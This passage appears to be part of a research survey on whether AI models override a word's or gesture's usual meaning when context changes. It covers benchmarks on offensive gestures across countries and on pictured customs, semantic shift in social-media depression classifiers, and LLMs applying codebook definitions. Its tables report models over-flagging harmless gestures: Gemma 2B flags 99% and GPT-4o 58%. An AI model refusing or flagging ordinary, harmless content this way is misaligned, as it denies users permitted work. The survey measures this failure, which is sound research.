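Newer models must have stopped making this mistake or become much better at recovering from it, since they could not otherwise finish so many levels so efficiently. This is some evidence of progress on override. But a model that wrongly thinks it is playing Breakout soon finds that nothing bounces, while a model that uses the old value of π after a prompt has redefined it usually gets no such feedback. Breakout is also only the model's guess about an unfamiliar game, which is probably easier to abandon than the meaning of a common word.

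Small changes to the puzzles could test override more directly. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 mostly score whether the final output is correct. It suggests varying the tasks in controlled ways to see whether a model's behaviour changes when the relevant structure does. In one variation, an arrow pointing left could mean that a shape should move right. A second version would use a meaningless squiggle to give the same instruction. If a model solved the squiggle version but failed the arrow version, that would suggest it had trouble overriding the arrow's usual meaning.

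## Gestures, new word senses and expert definitions in real use

Outside the laboratory, people change meanings for their own reasons, often without stating a rule. A gesture means different things in different countries, speakers put an old word to a new use, and researchers give an everyday word a technical definition. Misreadings can have real consequences. Richard Nixon offended audiences in South America by making a double "OK" sign, and George H. W. Bush offended Australians by making a V sign with his palm facing inwards.

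*Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) explains such cases with a distinction from the philosopher Charles Peirce. An icon resembles what it stands for, an index has a causal connection to it, and a symbol depends on convention. A circle of thumb and forefinger means "OK" in American culture but is deeply offensive in Turkey or Brazil, and the shape of the hand doesn't show which convention applies.

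### Gestures in 85 countries

In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola and colleagues collected 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. They started with travel advice, etiquette guides and anthropological studies, then added the United States, Canada and some countries where a gesture that offends Americans might be harmless. About five people rated each pair as hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive. The 268 raters came from the same region as the country in the pair, though not always from the country itself.

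In a direct test, the prompt named the country and either named the gesture or showed a photograph of it. Language models and VLMs had to rate how offensive the gesture was in that country, while image generators were expected to refuse to draw offensive gestures. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Offensive gestures flagged or refused | Harmless gestures flagged or refused |
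|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (image generator) | 10.7% | 1–7% |
| Imagen 3 (image generator) | 47.7% | 30% |
| GPT-4o (VLM) | 87% | 58% |
| Gemma 2B (language model) | 99% | 99% |

The gap between the two columns shows how well each model distinguishes offensive gestures from harmless ones. Gemma 2B caught almost every offensive gesture only because it called almost everything offensive. GPT-4o could tell them apart to some extent, but it still flagged more than half of the harmless gestures.

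Describing the scene, such as a man crossing his fingers at a women's gathering in Vietnam, made little difference to the language models, although it should have made the offence clearer. With these descriptions, DALL-E 3's refusals of offensive gestures fell to 4.5%, and the VLMs that already flagged too many harmless gestures flagged even more.

In the second test, the prompts gave the purpose of a gesture instead of describing the gesture itself. The test used ten gestures that are friendly or neutral in the United States. For example, an image generator had to show a person in Vietnam using their hand to wish someone luck. A picture counted as an error if it showed the American gesture, in this case crossed fingers, in a country where that gesture is offensive. DALL-E 3 made this error in 84.1% of cases and Imagen 3 in 60.5%. Language models had to suggest a gesture in words, and their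 error rates ranged from 19.0% for Gemma 2B to 69.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4 at 36.2%.

The image generators' results are good evidence that they default to the US meaning, because the prompts named another country and never mentioned the American gesture. A low error rate is harder to interpret. Gemma 2B had the lowest rate of any language model but could not tell offensive gestures from harmless ones in the direct test, so it may have avoided the American gestures for reasons unrelated to cultural knowledge.

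Each VLM received a photograph of the gesture and had to answer whether it could be used for the stated purpose in the stated country. GPT-4o wrongly answered "yes" in 82.8% of cases. The right answer was always "no", so a model that tends to agree with the user would do badly even if it could recognise offensive gestures. But GPT-4o had flagged 87% of offensive gestures in the direct test, so it probably approved many that it would have labelled offensive if asked directly. This comparison is rough because the two tests covered different sets of gestures, but it suggests that some of the errors came from failing to apply a known meaning. Similarly, the models that correctly identified a block's mass as irrelevant still changed their answers for its stopping distance.

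Yerukola and colleagues also compared the United States with other countries and concluded that all the models had a US bias. DALL-E 3's results fit this conclusion, since it refused 27% to 41% of gestures offensive in the United States and only 8% to 16% of those offensive elsewhere. GPT-4o's results fit less well. On gestures that are harmless in the United States but offensive in another country, it was right 86.7% of the time about the other country and 30% of the time about the United States. It evidently called most of these gestures offensive in both places instead of defaulting to their harmless American meaning. Each comparison used only about a dozen gestures, so the percentages are uncertain.

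GPT-4o's default therefore seems to depend on the question. It tended to find offence when given a prompt about offence, and to approve when given one about wishing someone luck.

### Newer models and a wider range of customs

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 VLMs on visible customs, including gestures, gifts, table manners and festivals. The benchmark has 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries, and the pictures in each pair differ in one relevant detail. In one pair, a guest at a Japanese celebration gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. The plate with four is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death".

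The prompt named the country, and the model had to classify each picture as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral. It scored a point only if it classified both pictures in a pair correctly. Guessing at random would score about 11%, and always giving the same answer would score 0%.

The team then added a written description of the picture and, in another version, replaced the picture with the description. The table gives the percentage of pairs the models got right.

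| Model | Picture | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 37.8 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 23.5 | 37.2 |
| Average of the 12 main models | 18.5 | 27.5 | 32.4 |

Descriptions helped, so part of the difficulty was seeing what the picture showed. But even GPT-5.2 got more than half of the pairs wrong when given only the description. The team concludes that reasoning about norms is harder for these models than vision, but acknowledges that the experiment does not cleanly separate the two. A description of a plate with four fish leaves out the tablecloth and the other guests, so it also identifies the detail to judge.

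Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the answer options overlap. The plate with four fish is offensive because the number four has a cultural meaning, so "culturally meaningful" is not clearly wrong. This could partly explain why most models identified offensive pictures poorly. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, GPT-5.2 got 17.9 for offensive pictures and 58.8 for meaningful ones.

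The team also trained two Qwen models on 64,000 generated pictures with explanations, after filtering out norms that appear in the benchmark. The smaller model's score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, above Gemini 3 Flash's, and the larger one's rose from 19.6% to 26.7%. Since the training norms were different, the models probably learned which kinds of detail matter and how to use the three labels. If so, some of their earlier errors did not come from ignorance of the norm.

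The results by country are not what a simple US bias would produce. For Kenya and India, 17 of the 21 models scored below their own overall average. But 15 did so for the United States, the same number as for China, Peru and Vietnam. Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and France were easier for most models. (The United States had only 92 pairs, compared with 410 for Vietnam.)

Photographs were also harder than generated pictures. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 58.4 on pictures generated from text and 37.0 on photographs from the web. Because these photographs made up only 7% of the pairs, its headline score may overstate how well it would do with ordinary photographs. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 are also no longer among the strongest models.

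NormViz keeps the country fixed and changes the picture, which tests whether a model notices a meaningful detail. A more direct test of a change in meaning would keep the picture and change the country, for example by asking about the same plate in Japan and in a country where four has no link with death. The gesture comparisons between the United States and other countries are closer to this design.

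### Words whose use changes over time

Word meanings also vary with time, and the date then acts as the context variable. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, distinguish three changes that can mislead a system trained on old posts:

- **New terms for old ideas:** People start to use a different word for something they already talked about.
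- **Old terms for new ideas:** People start to use a familiar word for something else.
- **A different mix of topics:** Words keep their meanings, but people talk more about some subjects, such as healthcare during a pandemic.

A word's meaning changes only when an old term is used for a new idea, which Harrigian and Dredze call "semantic shift" (others use the phrase for unseen classes). However, a different mix of topics can also change P(Y|X). For example, use of the word "suicide" on social media rose sharply in August 2019 after Jeffrey Epstein's death. The word's meaning had not changed, but a post that contained it became weaker evidence about the writer's own mental health.

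Harrigian and Dredze studied classifiers that estimate from people's posts whether they have depression. To find words whose use had changed, they adopted an existing measure based on word embeddings, which place words that occur in similar contexts close together. They made separate embeddings for two periods and compared each word's k nearest neighbours:

stability = number of neighbours shared by both periods / k.

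If three of the ten nearest neighbours of "panic" are the same in both periods, its stability is 0.3. Between 2019 and 2020, "panic" moved from fear towards panic buying, "cuts" from injuries towards the economy, and "strain" from discomfort towards the virus. "Doctors" also scored as unstable because people wrote less about their own appointments and more about frontline workers. The measure therefore also detects changes in context that leave a word's meaning the same. Harrigian and Dredze note that most of the shift they observed was existing senses becoming more or less common.

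They trained classifiers on four labelled datasets from Twitter and Reddit, using either all sufficiently common words or only the more stable ones. On data from later years, the classifiers that used only stable words were usually as accurate as the others or slightly more accurate. The largest gain was on a small Twitter dataset, where F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.677 to 0.715. On Reddit, most gains were about 0.01 or less.

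The choice of words had a much larger effect on the classifiers' estimates of how depression had changed between the spring of 2019 and the spring of 2020. Classifiers that used between 40% and 100% of the words had almost the same F1 on held-out posts. But the estimated change in the share of users with depression varied with the size of the vocabulary, by nearly 10 percentage points for classifiers trained on one dataset, and in some cases it switched from an increase to a decrease.

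The F1 scores could not reveal this problem, because the held-out posts came from the same years as the training posts, mostly well before the pandemic. In terms of the domain adaptation bound, the scores measured only the source error. There was no reliable record of which users were depressed in 2020, so the study shows that the estimates are fragile but not which one is right. Removing unstable words could also remove real evidence, since some people who wrote "isolated" during lockdown presumably were lonely.

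Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, separate changes of vocabulary from changes of meaning with different measures:

- **Vocabulary drift** is high when the nouns, verbs and other content words of a new text were rare in the training data. "The beagle was ecstatic" differs greatly from "The dog was happy" on this measure, although the meaning is similar.
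- **Structural drift** is high when the grammar is unfamiliar.
- **Semantic drift** is high when the same words have different internal representations in the new text. "That salamander is sick!" can mean that it is ill or, in slang, that it is very cool.

The team trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews from one year and tested them on reviews from later years, up to 2015. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. New slang could have reversed the meaning of some reviews without affecting this average much, as with swapped function names.

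They then used the drift measures to predict which reviews a classifier would get wrong. For a random pair of one correctly classified and one misclassified review, ranking by semantic drift puts them in the right order 58.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% for vocabulary drift and 50% for guessing. All three measures together reach 59.6%, so separating the kinds of drift helps, but only slightly.

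None of these measures shows whether the right answer has changed. Chang and colleagues focus on P(X) and leave changes in P(Y|X) to future work. An unfamiliar use of "sick" counts as semantic drift whether it turns a complaint into praise or describes an illness in a new setting. To tell these cases apart, someone has to label examples of the new use.

Both studies used much smaller models than today's. Both senses of "sick" probably appear many times in a current language model's training data, and the model can use the rest of the sentence to choose between them. A sense that appeared after training would be a harder test, since the model would have to infer the meaning from the input text.

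### Technical definitions of everyday words

Social scientists often deliberately change the meaning of a word and write the new meaning down in a codebook, a document that defines the categories into which people sort texts. Halterman and Keith (2024) point out in *Codebook LLMs* that two codebooks can define the same word differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a system for classifying political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. If a researcher only asks a model to find "protests", the model will use its own definition, which may match neither codebook's.

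Halterman and Keith converted three codebooks into prompts for language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. One codebook, for political violence in Pakistan, excludes clashes between a crowd and the police from its definition of a riot. These clashes usually count as a violent political demonstration. The other codebooks cover American protests and the policies in party manifestos.

Mistral-7B's errors on these tasks often matched everyday usage rather than the codebook's definitions. It labelled a sentence in favour of education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category. It also labelled an event a rally when "rally" appeared in the text's first sentence, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration. In one comparison on the Pakistani data, it did better when given only the category names than when also given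 their definitions.

Another test added an arbitrary exception to a category. The codebook was changed to exclude documents that discussed an elephant, and a sentence in support of elephants was added to the document. To pass, a model had to answer correctly in all four combinations of changed and unchanged texts, rejecting the category only when both changes were present. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B both did poorly. The exception is explicit and needs no cultural knowledge, so ignorance of the rule is not a good explanation for their failures. Still, a model that misclassified the original document would also fail this test.

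In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same three datasets but made the labels and definitions conflict. They kept all the definitions but attached each to a different label. For example, if the label "assassination" had the definition of a riot, the right label for a report of a riot would be "assassination". They tested Mistral-7B on 1,000 documents per dataset with ten rearrangements. The last column shows the result expected from choosing labels uniformly at random.

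| Dataset | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label | Gave no valid label | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests (8 labels) | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos (49 labels) | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions about as often as chance. On the Pakistani data, it kept the original label for only about a fifth of the documents, so the reassignment seems to have disrupted the old meanings too. It often followed neither meaning, like the small models that partly lost the old news categories without learning the new ones.

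Completely reassigning a word's meaning is more extreme than anything in a real codebook, which usually narrows or widens the ordinary meaning. Someone who saw "assassination" defined as a riot might suspect a mistake. Mishra and colleagues present the test as a way to diagnose what a model relies on, and note that it does not measure how well the model adopts new category boundaries.

Halterman and Keith found that training Mistral-7B on human-labelled documents raised its F1 on the Pakistani data from 0.53 to 0.82. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B similarly, then reassigned the definitions. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the model kept the original label more often than before training, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The share of answers that followed the definition changed by −4 to +2 points. A large gain in accuracy can therefore come from learning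 how past coders used the labels, and a researcher who later revises a definition may find that the trained model does not follow the revision.

Labelled examples in the prompt had a similar effect. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the 20 most similar documents from the Pakistani training data, its F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77. But choosing the most common label among the retrieved documents, with no language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the gain on the two datasets where examples helped most. When the team relabelled the examples to match the reassigned definitions, the models followed the new meanings much more often. A single solved example had similarly helped PaLM on Redefine. The practical lesson for someone revising a codebook is to relabel the examples too.

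A more realistic test would compare two plausible definitions of the same word. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) describes such a test for three newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers change only the definition in the prompt. They also paraphrase some definitions, because new wording can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same.

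### When people disagree about the meaning

When experimenters redefine a constant, their rule determines the right answer. No one has that authority over gestures or political categories, and people often disagree about them. In *Mind the Gesture*, raters' agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an alpha of about 0.43 for independent coders who applied a published codebook on politicians' claims of credit, which suggests that a written definition does not guarantee agreement.

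The rules for combining ratings determine what counts as an error. Yerukola and colleagues told raters to consider whether older generations, minorities or people in any one region might find a gesture offensive. They counted a gesture as offensive if at least three raters called it hateful, offensive or rude, or if one called it hateful. This policy is sensible for avoiding harm but produces some odd labels. For the "OK" sign in the United States, four raters chose "not offensive" and one chose "hateful", because some people use it as a coded white supremacist symbol. The dataset therefore labels the gesture offensive there, and a model that gives the majority's answer is marked wrong.

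Coded signs are especially difficult because their users may want outsiders to see only the ordinary meaning. A single label for each country also can't show how a sign's meaning changes with the setting. The rater who called the "OK" sign hateful had a political rally in mind, and the same sign in an office would probably be harmless.

Disagreement also limits the score that anyone could achieve. NormViz used the majority view of three local people and kept only 3,272 of 8,456 candidate pairs after checks on the pictures and labels, but one of the three may still have disagreed with a label that was kept. If a typical local person matched the majority on 85% of pictures, and errors on the two pictures in each pair were independent, that person would get only 72% of pairs right. The models' scores should be compared with a figure like this rather than 100%, although they are too low for disagreement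 to explain all the errors.

The human labels in codebook datasets contain mistakes too. Halterman and Keith checked samples by hand and judged the original label wrong in 4% to 10% of cases. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that defining the concept remains a primary task for researchers who use language models. Until they define it, a disagreement between a model and a human coder may show only that the two use the word differently.

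Asking a model for a meaning before asking it to use that meaning makes it easier to tell whether the model doesn't know the meaning or fails to apply it. In one version of the gesture test, language models first stated what the gesture meant in the country and then rated it. If researchers score both answers, a wrong meaning suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, while a correct meaning followed by a wrong rating suggests that it failed to apply what it knew. The same method would work for codebooks, where a model could first explain why a clash with the police is not a riot and then label the report.
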